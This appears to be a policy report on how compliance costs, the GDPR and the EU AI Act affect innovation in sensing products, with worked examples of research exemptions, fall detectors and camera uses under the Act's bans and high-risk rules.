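Suppose two companies sell doorbell cameras and earn €20 on each before compliance costs. The law requires documentation, legal advice and security tests that cost each company €100,000 a year, however many cameras it sells. The large company sells two million, so compliance costs it five cents per camera, or 0.25% of its profit. The small company sells 4,000, so compliance costs it €25 per camera and turns a profit of €80,000 into a loss of €20,000. It would have to sell 5,000 cameras to break even. If the law instead cost both companies €1 per camera, each would lose 5% of its profit.

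Compliance costs rise with company size, but probably more slowly than revenue. Silicon Continent, a commentary site, cites survey evidence that complying with the GDPR costs from $1.3 million for small companies to $70 million for larger ones. That is about 54 times as much, but many of the larger companies probably have far more than 54 times the revenue. The $1.3 million figure is very unlikely to be typical of start-ups, because many never have that much to spend.

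The dispute over the cost of the AI Act was also largely about fixed costs. When the European Commission proposed the law in 2021, it estimated that compliance for a high-risk AI system worth about €170,000 would cost €6,000 to €7,000, plus €3,000 to €7,500 for verification. The Commission drew on a study led by the Centre for European Policy Studies (CEPS), a Brussels think tank. The study also estimated that a company without a quality management system, meaning written procedures for design, testing and monitoring, would pay €193,000 to €330,000 to set one up and about €71,400 a year to maintain it.

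The Center for Data Innovation, a think tank affiliated with ITIF, used the CEPS figures to warn that a smaller company could pay up to €400,000 for one high-risk system, and that the law would cost the European economy €31 billion over five years. The €400,000 is roughly the highest set-up cost plus a year's maintenance. The CEPS researchers objected that many companies already had the required procedures, and that the expensive duties applied only to a minority of AI systems. Both sides used much the same data and disagreed mainly about how many companies would have to set up these procedures from scratch. All these figures are forecasts for a draft that legislators have since changed, so they are not evidence of what the AI Act has cost.

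Exempting small companies from a regulation may discourage them from growing past the size at which the exemption ends. In France, firms with 50 or more employees must set up a works council and a health and safety committee, among other duties. Aghion, Bergeaud and Van Reenen studied 182,347 French firms between 1994 and 2007 in *The Impact of Regulation on Innovation*. They found that the share of firms with patents generally rose with size but dropped suddenly just below 50 employees.

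Firms of that size might differ in other ways, so the economists also examined 20,640 manufacturers that exported goods. When demand in a firm's foreign markets grew for reasons outside its control, it usually patented more, but firms with 45 to 49 employees responded much less, apparently because they did not want to grow past the threshold. Using an economic model, Aghion and colleagues estimated that the rules act like a 2.6% tax on profit and reduce innovation across the economy by 5.7%, enough to lower annual growth from 1.7% to 1.6%.

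The drop below 50 employees is strong evidence because it appears exactly where the law changes. The 5.7% figure is less certain because it depends on the model. The study is about labour law, so its figures do not apply to privacy rules. It is still relevant to sensors because a privacy law that exempted companies with fewer than 50 employees would save the small camera company €100,000 a year, but might also give it a reason to stop hiring at 49.

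### The missing apps

The largest estimate of the GDPR's effect comes from *GDPR and the Lost Generation of Innovative Apps* (Janßen, Kesler and colleagues, 2022), which covers 4.1 million apps in Google's Play Store from July 2016 to October 2019. The number of available apps peaked at 2.8 million at the end of 2017 and fell by about 32% within a year. The rate at which new apps appeared fell by 47.2% after the law took effect.

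Most of the apps that disappeared had few users, so the apps that were never released are the greater concern. Developers are bad at predicting which apps will succeed, so a rule that deters half of new apps also prevents many that would have succeeded. The number of new apps that reached 10,000 installations fell by 43.7%, almost as much as the number of new apps overall.

The study's main weakness is the lack of a real comparison group. To isolate the GDPR's effect, the economists needed apps that the law did not affect, but it also covers foreign developers with European users. In the year after the GDPR took effect, 42.1% of apps by EU developers left the store. In six distant countries, including India and Japan, the figure ranged from 37.7% to 50%. These similar rates could reflect a worldwide effect of the GDPR or some other cause.

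Kollnig and Binns (2022), in *The Cost of the GDPR for Apps?*, think the drop in Play Store apps was largely due to Google, which had begun the first large purge of outdated and low-quality apps in the store's ten-year history. The store lost more than 116,000 apps on one day in March 2018, almost two months before the GDPR took effect. Apple's store had no comparable drop, and Europe produced less than 18% of the Play Store's revenue.

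Janßen and colleagues considered Google's policy changes but thought they came too early or too late to explain the exits. They found that 29.7% of apps that requested sensitive permissions, such as access to location or contacts, left within a quarter, compared with 15.6% of the others. The GDPR could explain this difference, but so could Google's purge, which targeted apps that collected sensitive data without a privacy policy. Their survey of 650 German developers is more direct evidence. One in seven had removed an app because of the new requirements and costs, and one in eleven had decided not to launch one.

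The fall in new apps is harder to blame on Google, because it was about as large in Apple's store. But in both stores it began before the GDPR took effect. Developers may have been anticipating the law, or the market may have been filling up. The GDPR probably deterred some apps, but the claim that it removed a third of all apps is not credible.

### Fewer deals than in America

Research on venture capital, the money that investors put into young companies, has a clearer comparison group. Jia, Jin and Wagman compared the number of deals in the EU and the United States before and after the GDPR took effect. This method, called difference-in-differences, uses the American trend to estimate what would have happened in the EU without the law. They found 26.1% fewer monthly deals in the EU than that estimate.

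The 26% figure measures a shortfall relative to the American trend, so it doesn't show that the number of European deals fell. If monthly deals had grown from 100 to 110 in Europe and from 100 to 149 in America, Europe would be 26% below the American trend despite its growth. Martin and von Grafenstein report that venture investment in the EU kept growing until 2021. ITIF's *GDPR Reduced EU VC Investment in Technology 26 Percent* (2025) also applies the figure to the amount invested, although it refers to the number of deals. The amounts fell relative to America as well, but by different percentages.

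The pattern within Europe suggests that the GDPR was at least partly responsible. INFORMS's *GDPR Has Dampened Investment in European Tech Ventures, Study Finds* (2021), a summary by the journal's publisher, reports a drop of about 31% for ventures that relied heavily on data and 30.3% for those up to three years old. Foreign investors also withdrew more than domestic ones, with a relative decline of 22.2% compared with 12.1%. Jia and colleagues suggest that foreigners found it harder to judge how national authorities would enforce the law.

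A rival explanation is that the American AI boom widened the gap in venture deals, particularly for companies that depend on data. AI investment more than doubled in the United States between 2018 and 2020 while it stagnated in Europe, and Martin and von Grafenstein think this may explain much of a similar gap in the use of cloud computing.

*How Does Privacy Regulation Affect Transatlantic Venture Investment?* (Jin, Leccese and colleagues, 2025) also compares industries that are more and less exposed to data rules, which removes the effect of anything that hit all European start-ups equally. Financing rounds with American investors and no EU participants fell by 19.2% in the more exposed European industries relative to the less exposed ones. A general European slump is therefore an unlikely explanation, but the AI boom, which also favoured data-heavy industries in America, remains a possible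 one. The data end in 2019, so they do not show whether the investors later came back.

### Fewer new products, more improved ones

*The Impact of the EU General Data Protection Regulation on Product Innovation* (Blind, Niebel and Rammer, 2023) used an annual survey of innovation in German companies and found that, up to 2020, the GDPR had changed the kind of innovation they did without reducing their total innovation output. Sales of products that were new to a company but already on the market rose by 1.8%, while sales of products that were new to the market fell by 0.9%. The economists attribute this partly to a Porter effect. They argue that the law made companies reorganise their data, which revealed ways to improve existing products, but that the work left fewer resources for developing entirely new ones.

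An earlier version of the study, *The Impact of the EU General Data Protection Regulation on Innovation* (Rammer, Blind and Niebel, 2022), reported that the law had stimulated additional innovation, even among firms that said it had complicated their efforts. Martin and von Grafenstein doubt that this was worth much to the firms. A company that rebuilds a product to comply with the law may report an innovation even if its customers would not pay more for it. The study also had no German firms outside the GDPR for comparison, so it could only compare firms that felt the law's effects more strongly with those that felt them less.

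The French labour rules, by contrast, reduced only incremental patents, presumably because a firm that is going to cross the 50-employee threshold wants to grow well beyond it. Regulation can therefore favour either small improvements or new inventions, depending on whether firms bear the cost when they grow, as in France, or when they use data.

Companies are much more negative. In each annual survey since 2020 by Bitkom, the German digital industry association, between 56% and 100% of responding companies have said that the GDPR made innovation projects fail or kept the companies from trying them. Only 14% said so in 2019. These companies have an interest in lighter rules, and the surveys do not show how valuable the projects were. But the increase may also mean the effect builds up over time. If so, studies that end in 2019 or 2020 would miss most of it.

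### What newer studies add

Work from 2025 and 2026 has, on balance, widened the range of estimates. Tomić and Dragičević, whose findings are the most favourable to regulation, studied 4.7 million European patent applications. After the GDPR, applications in computer security and cryptography grew by 22.6% in the EU and 47.4% in the United States. Among applications with applicants from several countries or inventors from at least three, which they treat as higher in quality, growth was 70.9% in the EU and 44.2% in the United States. They conclude that the law discouraged low-value patents while better ones increased.

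But the GDPR creates demand for computer security and cryptography, so patents in these fields cannot show how many products that use personal data companies gave up. The quality filter also measures international collaboration as much as quality. Compared with a weighted combination of the United States and Japan that had followed a similar path before 2018, the EU ended up 4.6 percentage points lower, a difference that could easily be due to chance (p = 0.25).

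Their result for the AI Act is even weaker. Core AI patents grew by 97.9% in the EU and 78.6% in the United States, but the data cover only one year after the "shock", 2021, when the Commission had just proposed the law and nobody had to comply with it. Yoon, Belkhouja and Dau (2025) argue in *Privacy protection laws, national culture, and artificial intelligence innovation around the world* that the announcement of the GDPR reduced AI innovation in the countries it affected.

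*Privacy Regulation and R&D Investments* (2025) looks at pharmaceutical and biotechnology companies among the world's largest investors in research. Four years after strict privacy laws took effect, the companies subject to them were spending about 39% less on research and development. A large effect is plausible in this industry because drug research depends on health data, but 39% is far more than most other studies have found. For the GDPR, the fourth year was 2022, soon after the pandemic disrupted research budgets.

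The closest evidence on sensing products comes from California. Canayaz, Kantorovitch and Mihet, whose study Martin and von Grafenstein discuss, examined companies that sell voice-controlled AI products after the state restricted trade in personal data. Companies that held a lot of data on their own customers gained in customer satisfaction and financial performance. A company that already has microphones in millions of homes can improve its product with its own recordings, while a newcomer would have to buy data. A privacy rule can therefore protect the largest collectors of data from competition, even if every company pays the same to comply.

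Martin and von Grafenstein concluded that the GDPR has a significant negative effect on innovation overall, although they had expected modest effects at most. The evidence that the effect is negative is fairly good, because surveys and most of the econometric studies agree. The size of the effect is much less certain. Most estimates are small, and most of the data end around 2021.

### Lost products and lost welfare

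A missing app is a loss only if people would have been better off with it. Janßen and colleagues tried to estimate the loss with a model of how readily users switch between apps. They found that the GDPR would eventually reduce consumer surplus, the value users get beyond what they pay, by about 32% if the law removes apps at random. The loss is 17.5% if developers can partly predict which apps will fail, and about 13% if users find it much easier to replace one app with another.

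Janßen and colleagues also compared the loss, $28.74 per user per year, with the gain in privacy. The average app requested 1.42 sensitive permissions before the GDPR and 1.32 afterwards. Earlier research estimated that each permission costs a user between $0.25 and $2.50 a year, so for someone with 45 apps the improvement was worth between $1.13 and $11.25 a year. On these figures the law costs users more than it gives them, although they hesitate to draw conclusions about policy from their results alone.

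The calculation values privacy by what an app's users would pay for it, so it leaves out bystanders, which is a serious omission for sensors. It doesn't count a visitor whose voice ends up on a company's servers, or a tenant who avoids a burglary because an app never recorded when the flat was empty. Leaving out such benefits makes any privacy law look worse than it is. The studies of deals and patents do not estimate benefits.

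The benefits may also be smaller than the law's supporters hope. Just before the GDPR took effect, European news sites placed an average of about 87 third-party cookies, small files that help companies track people across websites, on European visitors' devices. The number fell to about 32 and then rose to 58. Martin and von Grafenstein attribute the limited effect on tracking partly to lenient enforcement, which also allowed companies to keep much of the data they needed to innovate. Stricter enforcement would probably protect people's privacy better but also hinder innovation more.

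### Is regulation why Europe lags?

Europe's technology sector is smaller than America's, and Mario Draghi's 2024 report for the European Commission named regulatory burden as one of the main causes. But the GDPR, which has applied since 2018, cannot have created the gap in research and development spending, although it could have helped to keep it open. Tomić and Dragičević show that the United States already spent more than Europe in 2005, by 0.82% of GDP. The gap grew to 1.40% by 2023, but gradually, with no acceleration after the GDPR or either of the other two regulatory packages they studied.

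They also used data from 33 countries to estimate how much various factors contribute to the gap:

| Factor | Estimated share of the gap |
|---|---|
| Fragmented capital markets | 51% |
| Fewer high-technology industries | 48% |
| Less public spending on research | 34% |
| Less venture capital | 12% |
| Smaller integrated market | 8% |
| Stricter regulation | 1.7% |

The shares add up to more than 100% because the factors overlap. For regulation, the 95% confidence interval runs from −4.0% to 9.7%, so its contribution may be zero.

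This is good evidence against blaming regulation in general for most of the gap, but it leaves open how much digital rules contributed. The study measured regulation with an OECD index of product market rules, which covers things like state ownership and barriers to entering a market. A country could score well on that index and still have very strict privacy law. The high-technology share is also ambiguous, because if strict rules had kept technology companies small, the calculation would attribute the damage to the mix of industries.

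Regulation and fragmentation partly overlap as explanations. Capital markets are fragmented partly because each country has its own company, tax and insolvency law. National authorities also apply the GDPR differently, so a company that sells sensors in several countries may still need legal advice in each, even though a single European privacy law should in principle reduce this kind of legal fragmentation.

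Weak capital markets can also make a privacy law more damaging. Jia and colleagues found that foreign investors withdrew most after the GDPR, and European start-ups depend on them partly because there is less venture capital at home. A camera company in Berlin that loses its American backer has fewer alternatives than one in Boston, so the same rule could reduce innovation more in Europe than in the United States.

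## Freedom of research and where research exemptions end

The apps, deals and patents in these economic studies mostly belonged to commercial companies. Lawmakers tend to be more lenient with people who only want to study a technology, mainly through research exemptions, which free scientific work from some of the duties that apply to products and services. These exemptions work well as long as officials can tell research from a service. This can be difficult with sensors, because a device on a hospital ceiling may collect data for a study and alert the nurses at the same time.

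### The case for research freedom, and for limits

Article 13 of the EU's Charter of Fundamental Rights provides that scientific research "shall be free of constraint". Article 8 of the same Charter protects personal data, so Article 13 does not give researchers an unlimited right to record people.

Sensing research can produce knowledge that is hard to get in other ways. *Designing the Personal Data Stream* (Shilton, Burke and colleagues, 2009) described a phone application that recorded its users' location every few seconds and inferred whether they were walking, cycling or driving. It combined this with air quality data to estimate their exposure to particulate pollution during the day. Residents could use similar tools to document pollution from a nearby chemical plant. Accessibility research also depends on recordings, because software that describes a street to a blind person has to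 be trained on footage of streets with people in them.

Independent researchers also find things that manufacturers have little reason to publish. Academics showed that Samsung's platform received readings that no automation needed, and that a bedside monitor's data traffic revealed when its user slept. If they had needed the manufacturers' permission, the public might never have learned of either finding.

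Research in public places can record people who never agreed to take part. In 2014, researchers at Duke University in North Carolina filmed more than 2,000 people on campus with eight cameras, to improve software that follows a person from one camera to the next. They put the footage online, and researchers at Chinese surveillance companies were among those who used it before Duke withdrew it in 2019. The project had departed from the plan that the university's ethics board approved.

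A published method can spread even further than a data set. In 2025, a team at the Karlsruhe Institute of Technology identified nearly all of 197 volunteers from signals that ordinary Wi-Fi devices send unencrypted. Publishing the result warned the public, but it also showed anyone who wants to track people that the method works. Data protection law can do little about this, because it governs what researchers do with personal data, and a description of an algorithm usually doesn't include any.

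Shilton and colleagues feared that phones could become "the most widespread, embedded surveillance system in history". They proposed a "personal data vault" between the phone and its applications, with filters that let participants decide what to share and change their minds later. Participants would then be more like co-investigators. The vault suits a study of someone's own commute, but it gives no control to a passer-by who appears in a participant's photograph.

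### What the AI Act exempts

The AI Act has two research exemptions. Article 2(6) excludes AI systems developed and put into service solely for scientific research and development. Article 2(8) excludes research, testing and development before a system goes on the market or into service. The second exemption applies equally to companies and universities, but it does not cover testing in real-world conditions, which has its own rules.

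The Article 2(6) exemption depends on purpose and can apply for as long as the system's "sole" purpose is research. A university that studies a fall detector while nurses rely on its alerts has arguably given the detector a second purpose. The Article 2(8) exemption depends on timing and ends when the system is released, even if the developer's motives were scientific.

Neither exemption affects other laws. Researchers who record an identifiable person must comply with the GDPR from the first recording, even if the AI Act never applies to their work.

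### What the GDPR relaxes

The GDPR has no general exemption for research. It relaxes particular duties, provided that researchers adopt the safeguards in Article 89. The European Data Protection Board (EDPB), in which national privacy authorities coordinate their work, published draft guidance on these rules in April 2026. The EDPB's *Guidelines 1/2026 on processing of personal data for scientific research purposes* (2026) explain how far the main concessions go:

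- **Reuse.** An organisation normally has to check whether a new use of data is compatible with the original purpose. The GDPR presumes that research is compatible, so a hospital could study its old Wi-Fi logs without this check, although it would still need a legal basis.
- **Storage.** Researchers may keep data after the original purpose has ended, for example for a follow-up study.
- **Consent.** Participants can give "broad consent" to an area of research when nobody yet knows the exact projects, if researchers add safeguards to make up for the vagueness.
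- **Deletion and objection.** Researchers may refuse to delete data if deletion would seriously impair the study. They may also reject an objection if they need the data for a task in the public interest.

In return, researchers must use anonymous data if that is enough for the study, and otherwise pseudonymised data, in which a code replaces the name. They may use directly identifying data only if the study strictly requires it. Other safeguards include independent ethical oversight and secure computing environments. According to a factsheet from the EDPB (2026), these responsibilities apply from the design of the project to the publication of results and storage of data.

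The GDPR excuses researchers from telling people how their data is used if this would be impossible or take disproportionate effort, but only if they did not collect the data directly from those people. European authorities treat observation with cameras or Wi-Fi tracking as direct collection, so researchers who install a sensor in a corridor generally have to inform the people who walk past it.

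### Ethics review and its gaps

An ethics committee reviews a study before it begins and can demand changes or refuse approval. In Europe, national law, a funder or the university usually requires this review. The GDPR does not require it for every project.

In the United States, the main federal rules for research on people, known as the Common Rule, apply to studies that the government conducts or funds. Many universities also review their other studies, but the rules usually don't cover experiments that a company funds itself. However, the Food and Drug Administration requires ethics review for medical device trials regardless of who pays.

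The Common Rule also has gaps that matter for sensors. It protects information about living people that researchers obtain through interaction, or that is both identifiable and private. "Private" covers behaviour in settings where people can reasonably expect not to be observed or recorded, which excludes much of what happens in a street. The rule also exempts some research that observes public behaviour, including by video and audio recording, for instance when nobody could readily identify the people in the data.

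Another gap is that, under the Common Rule, ethics boards should not count the possible long-range effects of applying a study's findings as risks of the study. A board could reject a Wi-Fi experiment because volunteers might get hurt, but not because a government might later use the technique to follow dissidents. This restriction is defensible because a board that judged the political consequences of knowledge could easily become a censor, but it means that nobody in the process has to consider how the technique might be used for surveillance.

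### A fall detector on its way to market

Suppose university researchers want to detect falls from Wi-Fi signals. A person's body reflects radio waves, so movement changes the strength and timing of the signals that reach a receiver. A fall typically causes a rapid change followed by stillness. The researchers train software on labelled examples until it can distinguish a fall from someone sitting down heavily.

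The researchers begin with twenty volunteers who drop onto mats in a laboratory. The AI Act imposes no duties at this stage. The GDPR already applies if the researchers can link the recordings to the volunteers. In that case, they need a legal basis, such as consent, and must explain the study and protect the data. An ethics committee will probably ask about injuries and whether volunteers can withdraw.

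Healthy volunteers on mats don't fall the way frail patients do, so the team moves to a hospital ward. If the detector is used only for research and no one acts on its output, Article 2(6) still gives the university a good argument that the AI Act does not apply. A company testing a planned product on the same ward cannot rely on Article 2(8), because that exemption does not cover tests in real-world conditions. If the detector is a medical device, the EU's rules on clinical investigations also apply.

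The privacy duties also grow. Records of a patient's falls are health data, so the team needs explicit consent or a national law that permits the research. Consent must be freely given, which is harder to ensure when patients depend on the people asking for it. Nurses, cleaners and visitors also disturb the signals, and after the Karlsruhe experiment the researchers can hardly assume these traces are anonymous. A notice at the entrance would inform visitors, but most could not realistically turn back.

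The AI Act exemptions end once a company sells the detector or puts it into service for patient care. The company's duties then depend on the detector's risk class. The GDPR's research rules do not cover everyday monitoring either, so whoever runs the detector needs another legal basis.

| Stage | AI Act | GDPR | Ethics review |
|---|---|---|---|
| Laboratory volunteers | No duties | Legal basis, information and research safeguards | Usual at universities; in the US, mandatory with federal funding |
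| Hospital ward | Rules on real-world testing, unless the system serves research alone | In addition, a ground for using health data and notice to visitors and staff | Usual; in the US, mandatory for trials of medical devices |
| Product on sale | Duties of its risk class | Ordinary duties, with research rules only for genuine studies | None for ordinary use |

### Is product development science?

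Suppose 5,000 homes have the detector, and the company wants to keep their recordings for years to train a better version. If this is scientific research, the company can skip the compatibility check, keep the recordings longer and sometimes refuse to delete them. None of these exemptions cover ordinary product improvement.

Wolters Kluwer's *Mission without definition no more?* points out that EU law has given research special treatment for more than 30 years with little formal definition of it. A recital of the GDPR, an explanatory passage that is not binding in itself, favours a broad interpretation that includes technological development and privately funded research. The EDPB accepts this but does not want the term stretched beyond its common meaning. It proposes six factors, including a methodical approach and adherence to ethical standards. A project that meets all six is presumed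 to be research, and for any other project the label has to be justified.

A for-profit project can still qualify as scientific research. The law firm Baker Botts notes in *EDPB issues draft guidelines for use of personal data for scientific research* that drug companies' clinical trials can qualify. The EDPB also gives genuine research, commercial or not, considerable weight when a company's interests have to be balanced against people's privacy.

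In November 2025, the European Commission proposed a binding definition of scientific research as part of the Digital Omnibus, a package of amendments. The definition would include research that supports innovation, "such as technological development and demonstration", and would expressly allow a commercial aim. *What Counts as Scientific Research?* (Wyber, 2026) describes the opposing versions that the two members of the European Parliament in charge of the file have since proposed. Aura Salla's version follows the OECD's template for research and development, which can include work on new products. Marina Kaljurand's would limit the term to autonomous research in the public interest and delete the sentence about commercial aims.

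Some other members want no definition, because a definition would widen access to lighter duties. Wyber, who argues from the standpoint of universities and libraries, replies that having none would leave researchers with the uncertainty they already face. The digital rights network EDRi, however, in its *Assessment of the first draft* (2026), welcomed the removal of the definition from an early text by the Council of the EU, which represents the member states. The Council's presidency later brought a definition back because several delegations had asked for one.

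The resulting June draft, the Council of the EU's *Proposal for a Regulation of the European Parliament and of the Council* (2026), applies a test of whether researchers work autonomously, follow the methods and ethical standards of their field, and produce verifiable and transparent results. Companies can qualify and may use the results commercially. For the fall detector, this test seems better than one based on who pays. A company that published its methods and error rates could fairly claim to be doing research, but one that only adjusted the alarm to reduce complaints could not. However, the draft lets researchers withhold results to protect trade secrets, which a company could use to qualify while publishing very little.

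*Position Statement Digital Omnibus*, from the research funders in Science Europe, also proposes defining research by its methods, whatever it may contribute to innovation. On AI, the research coalition EARE (2026) wants legal certainty for "research-driven AI development", while some members of the European Parliament would exclude the development and training of AI from the definition altogether. That exclusion would suit sensing research poorly. Training a model is the central step in the fall study, so even the university's work with twenty volunteers could lose its status as research.

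### Legitimate interest and AI training

The Digital Omnibus would also affect companies that do not claim to be doing research. The GDPR allows an organisation to use personal data without consent if it needs the data for a legitimate interest and the interests of the people concerned do not outweigh that interest. AI companies already rely on this basis to train models, but that use is legally contested. The Commission proposed to name developing and operating AI in the GDPR as possible legitimate interests.

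The Council of the EU's *Digital rulebook* (2026) announced that the member states agreed on their position on 21 October 2026. This position is a negotiating mandate and does not change any law yet. Rudl's *Mehr KI-Training, weniger Datenschutz* (2026) reports that the European Parliament should settle its own position in February 2027 and that the two institutions will then negotiate with the Commission. The separate AI part of the package, which postponed deadlines in the AI Act, has been in force since July 2026.

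KIberblick's *Daten-Omnibus* (2026), a German analysis of the mandate, explains that companies would still have to weigh their interests against those of the people whose data they use. Training material could contain sensitive data, such as health data, only incidentally. A company that found such data would have to delete it or, if this was technically impossible, keep it out of the model's output and away from third parties. White reports in *EU member states finalize negotiating stance on Digital Omnibus* that the Council also kept the existing definition of personal data.

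The privacy organisation noyb calls the change a "digital expropriation". noyb's *AI*, a statement published two days after the agreement, argues that AI companies' profits would generally override people's rights, and that the promised safeguards only repeat existing duties. The second point is largely right. The first goes further than KIberblick's reading, in which the balancing test survives, although a company that carries out the test itself has an obvious reason to decide in its own favour. Truth on the Market's *EU Digital Omnibus Hands the Wheel to the Referee* (2026) made the opposite complaint in June, that the Council was preparing to deliver less reform than the Commission had proposed.

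The most concrete worry for bystanders is camera glasses. Soares (2026), in *EU Privacy Overhaul Could Let Meta Use Smart Glasses Footage to Train AI*, warns that the amendments could make it easier to train AI models on footage wearers take of strangers. If a wearer records a café and the footage reaches the manufacturer, the company could cite its legitimate interest in developing AI. The other customers would then have to object to keep their faces and conversations out of the training data.

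The Commission proposed an unconditional right to object to such uses. The Council removed it and referred instead to the existing right in Article 21 of the GDPR, which requires people to give reasons based on their own situation and lets a company continue if it has compelling grounds. Bystanders would therefore keep their current right but not gain the stronger one.

The objection is plausible, but the amendments would not make all such footage available. The balancing test takes account of what people reasonably expect from their relationship with a company, and a stranger in a café has no relationship with the manufacturer. Under the June draft, the exception for incidental sensitive data also does not cover data that an AI system acquires directly while in use. That would help if the glasses recorded a conversation about someone's illness, but less if they recorded an ordinary face,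 which the GDPR treats as sensitive only if someone processes it to identify the person.

An unconditional right would have been stronger, but people could use it only if they knew about the recording. In a survey by the German organisation HateAid, which Soares cites, 61% of adults did not recognise the light on Meta's glasses as a recording signal. Even someone who noticed the signal would struggle to find out whether the manufacturer had used the footage for training.

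## Banning some uses and grading the rest by risk

Once a product such as the fall detector is on sale, the AI Act classifies its risk mainly by its purpose. A camera may therefore be legal at the entrance to an office but illegal above the desks if it runs different software. A law that classified devices rather than uses would have to allow both cameras or ban both, even though only one use is harmful.

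The AI Act bans a short list of uses. It allows a longer list of "high-risk" uses if the provider, usually the company that develops the system and sells it under its own name, first meets safety and documentation requirements. A few other uses carry duties to inform people. The Act regulates most remaining systems lightly, although the GDPR still applies whenever they handle personal data.

### Four bans on sensing

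Four of the bans in Article 5 of the AI Act directly concern sensing. They have applied since 2 February 2025, according to *Prohibited practices*, a page by the German regulator Bundesnetzagentur. *Amendments made to the AI Act by the Digital Omnibus on AI* (2026), a copy of the Act marked up by the law firm Osborne Clarke, gives their current wording.

Nobody may use AI to build or expand a face-recognition database by untargeted scraping of face images from the internet or CCTV footage. The ban has no stated exceptions, but because it is limited to untargeted scraping, it presumably doesn't cover collecting pictures of one wanted person.

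Employers and schools may not use AI to infer people's emotions, except for medical or safety reasons. A shop may still use it to analyse customers' moods, but this counts as a high-risk use. The European Commission's *Biometrics*, a list of worked examples, classes pain and fatigue as physical states rather than emotions, so a camera that detects a driver falling asleep does not count as emotion recognition.

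The AI Act also prohibits systems that sort individuals by their biometric data to deduce their race, religious or philosophical beliefs, political opinions, trade union membership, sex life or sexual orientation. Developers may still label or filter lawfully acquired biometric datasets, and police may categorise biometric data. The ban does not cover deducing health, age or gender. The Commission treats a system that detects early signs of disease from a patient's gait as high-risk, and one that guesses a customer's gender from typing patterns as neither banned nor high-risk.

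The most elaborate ban concerns live biometric identification by police in publicly accessible places. This means comparing people's faces or other features with a database, without their active involvement and without significant delay. The police may do it only if it is strictly necessary for one of three purposes:

- to find missing people or specific victims of abduction, trafficking or sexual exploitation
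- to prevent an imminent threat to life or physical safety, or a genuine threat of a terrorist attack
- to locate or identify a suspect in one of the serious crimes listed in the Act, if it carries a maximum sentence of at least four years

Even then, the police may use the practice only if their member state has chosen to pass a law permitting it. They must complete a fundamental rights impact assessment, register the system and get approval from a judge or an independent authority for each use. The approval must limit the time, the area and the people sought. In an emergency the police may start without approval, but they must apply for it within 24 hours, and if it is refused they must stop and delete everything. They may not make a decision that has an adverse legal effect on someone based only on a match.

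This ban covers only use by law enforcement, so a company may still sell live face recognition. A supermarket that searches its customers' faces for known shoplifters is also outside the ban, though it needs a legal ground under the GDPR for handling sensitive data.

### How a system becomes high-risk

An AI system is high-risk if it is a product covered by certain EU safety laws, or a safety component of one, and that product needs an outside assessment before sale. A fall detector that counts as a medical device could qualify. The 2026 amendments narrowed this category so that features that only add convenience no longer count as safety components, unless their failure would endanger someone. A wireless sensor also does not become high-risk merely because its radio needs outside approval.

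A system can also be high-risk because Annex III of the AI Act lists its use. The annex covers eight areas, including employment, essential services, law enforcement and biometrics. For biometrics, it lists remote identification, categorisation by sensitive characteristics and emotion recognition.

Whether a system is high-risk depends on its intended purpose, which the provider sets out in its instructions, advertising and technical documents. The European Commission's *Draft Commission guidelines on the classification of high-risk AI systems* (2026) explain that a provider cannot avoid the high-risk class by having a human approve each result. Nor can it do so by splitting a system into harmless-looking parts, because authorities will assess the parts together if they jointly serve a listed use. This joint assessment partly solves the problem of sensors that reveal more together than separately,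 but only where someone has designed the combination for a listed use.

Suppose a company wants to sell software that finds known shoplifters in a shop's camera feed. Before the first sale, it would have to identify the foreseeable risks, including those from foreseeable misuse, and reduce them to an acceptable level. It would have to test the software against thresholds chosen in advance, use data that represent the people the software will scan, and check for biases that could lead to discrimination. It would also need technical documentation, automatic logs, instructions for the shop and a way for staff to oversee the system. Among the uses in Annex III, only biometric ones can require an outside assessor.

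The risk management duty covers only risks that a provider can reasonably reduce through design or technical information. The company could lower the rate of false matches, but it could do much less about a shop manager who shares the list of suspects with other businesses.

A provider may exempt a system with a listed use if it poses no significant risk and performs, for example, a narrow procedural task or a preparatory one. Systems that profile people, by automatically evaluating their behaviour, health or other personal characteristics, can never be exempted. Providers make this assessment themselves, and nobody has to approve the exemption before the system goes on sale. They must document the assessment, register the system and give authorities the file on request.

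### One camera, four uses

Suppose a museum installs a ceiling camera to count visitors. The software detects each person and adds one to the total without identifying anyone, so it is outside the high-risk class. The Commission's examples include a similar system that uses heat cameras to count train passengers. To avoid counting the same visitor twice, the museum might store a template of each face and compare new arrivals with the stored templates. That would bring the system much closer to remote biometric identification, even if nobody attached names to the templates.

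If the museum used the camera to find out whether its guards were bored or angry, the ban on reading emotions at work would apply. If it used the same software on visitors, the software would count as high-risk. Both rules could apply to a single call-centre conversation, since the Commission counts analysing the customer's anger as high-risk, while analysing the agent's would normally be illegal.

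The museum could also use the camera to open a staff door. Recital 54 of the AI Act excludes systems that confirm someone's identity solely to unlock a device or give access to premises. The employees are actively involved because they have registered their faces and step up to the door on purpose. The AI Act adds no high-risk duties, but the GDPR still treats their facial templates as sensitive data.

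Finally, the police might connect the camera to a database and search the crowd for a suspect. They could do this live only under one of the three exceptions. If they searched the recordings the next day, the system would be high-risk instead. The AI Act counts "limited short delays" as live, to prevent circumvention, but sets no limit in minutes. If officers followed the suspect from camera to camera by jacket colour, without using biometric data, the Commission would not class the software as high-risk.

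| Use of the camera | Treatment under the AI Act | What would change it |
|---|---|---|
| Counting visitors | Not high-risk | Identifying visitors from their faces |
| Reading workers' emotions | Banned | A medical or safety purpose, or analysing customers instead |
| Unlocking a staff door | Not high-risk | Searching the faces of passers-by |
| Live police search for a suspect | Banned, with narrow exceptions | Searching recordings later, or following clothing |

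### Sixteen more months

The high-risk duties in this scheme do not apply yet. They were due to start on 2 August 2026 for the uses in Annex III and a year later for AI in regulated products, but the European Parliament and Council's *Digital Omnibus on AI* (2026) postponed them to 2 December 2027 and 2 August 2028. This amending law entered into force on 27 July 2026, according to White & Case's *EU AI Omnibus enters into force, amending the AI Act*. It kept the four sensing bans and added two more, on AI that generates sexual images of real people without their consent and on AI that generates child sexual abuse material. The new bans have applied since 2 December 2026.

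The lawmakers' main reason for the delay was that technical standards were late. A provider must show, for example, that its data are "sufficiently representative", and a standard would specify how. Without one, a small camera company would have to pay for legal and technical advice that a later standard might contradict. Many member states were also late in setting up the authorities and assessors that the system depends on. The European Commission's guidelines on classification were due by 2 February 2026, but it published only a draft, on 19 May. Secure Privacy, a vendor of compliance software, reports that the final version should follow by the end of 2026.

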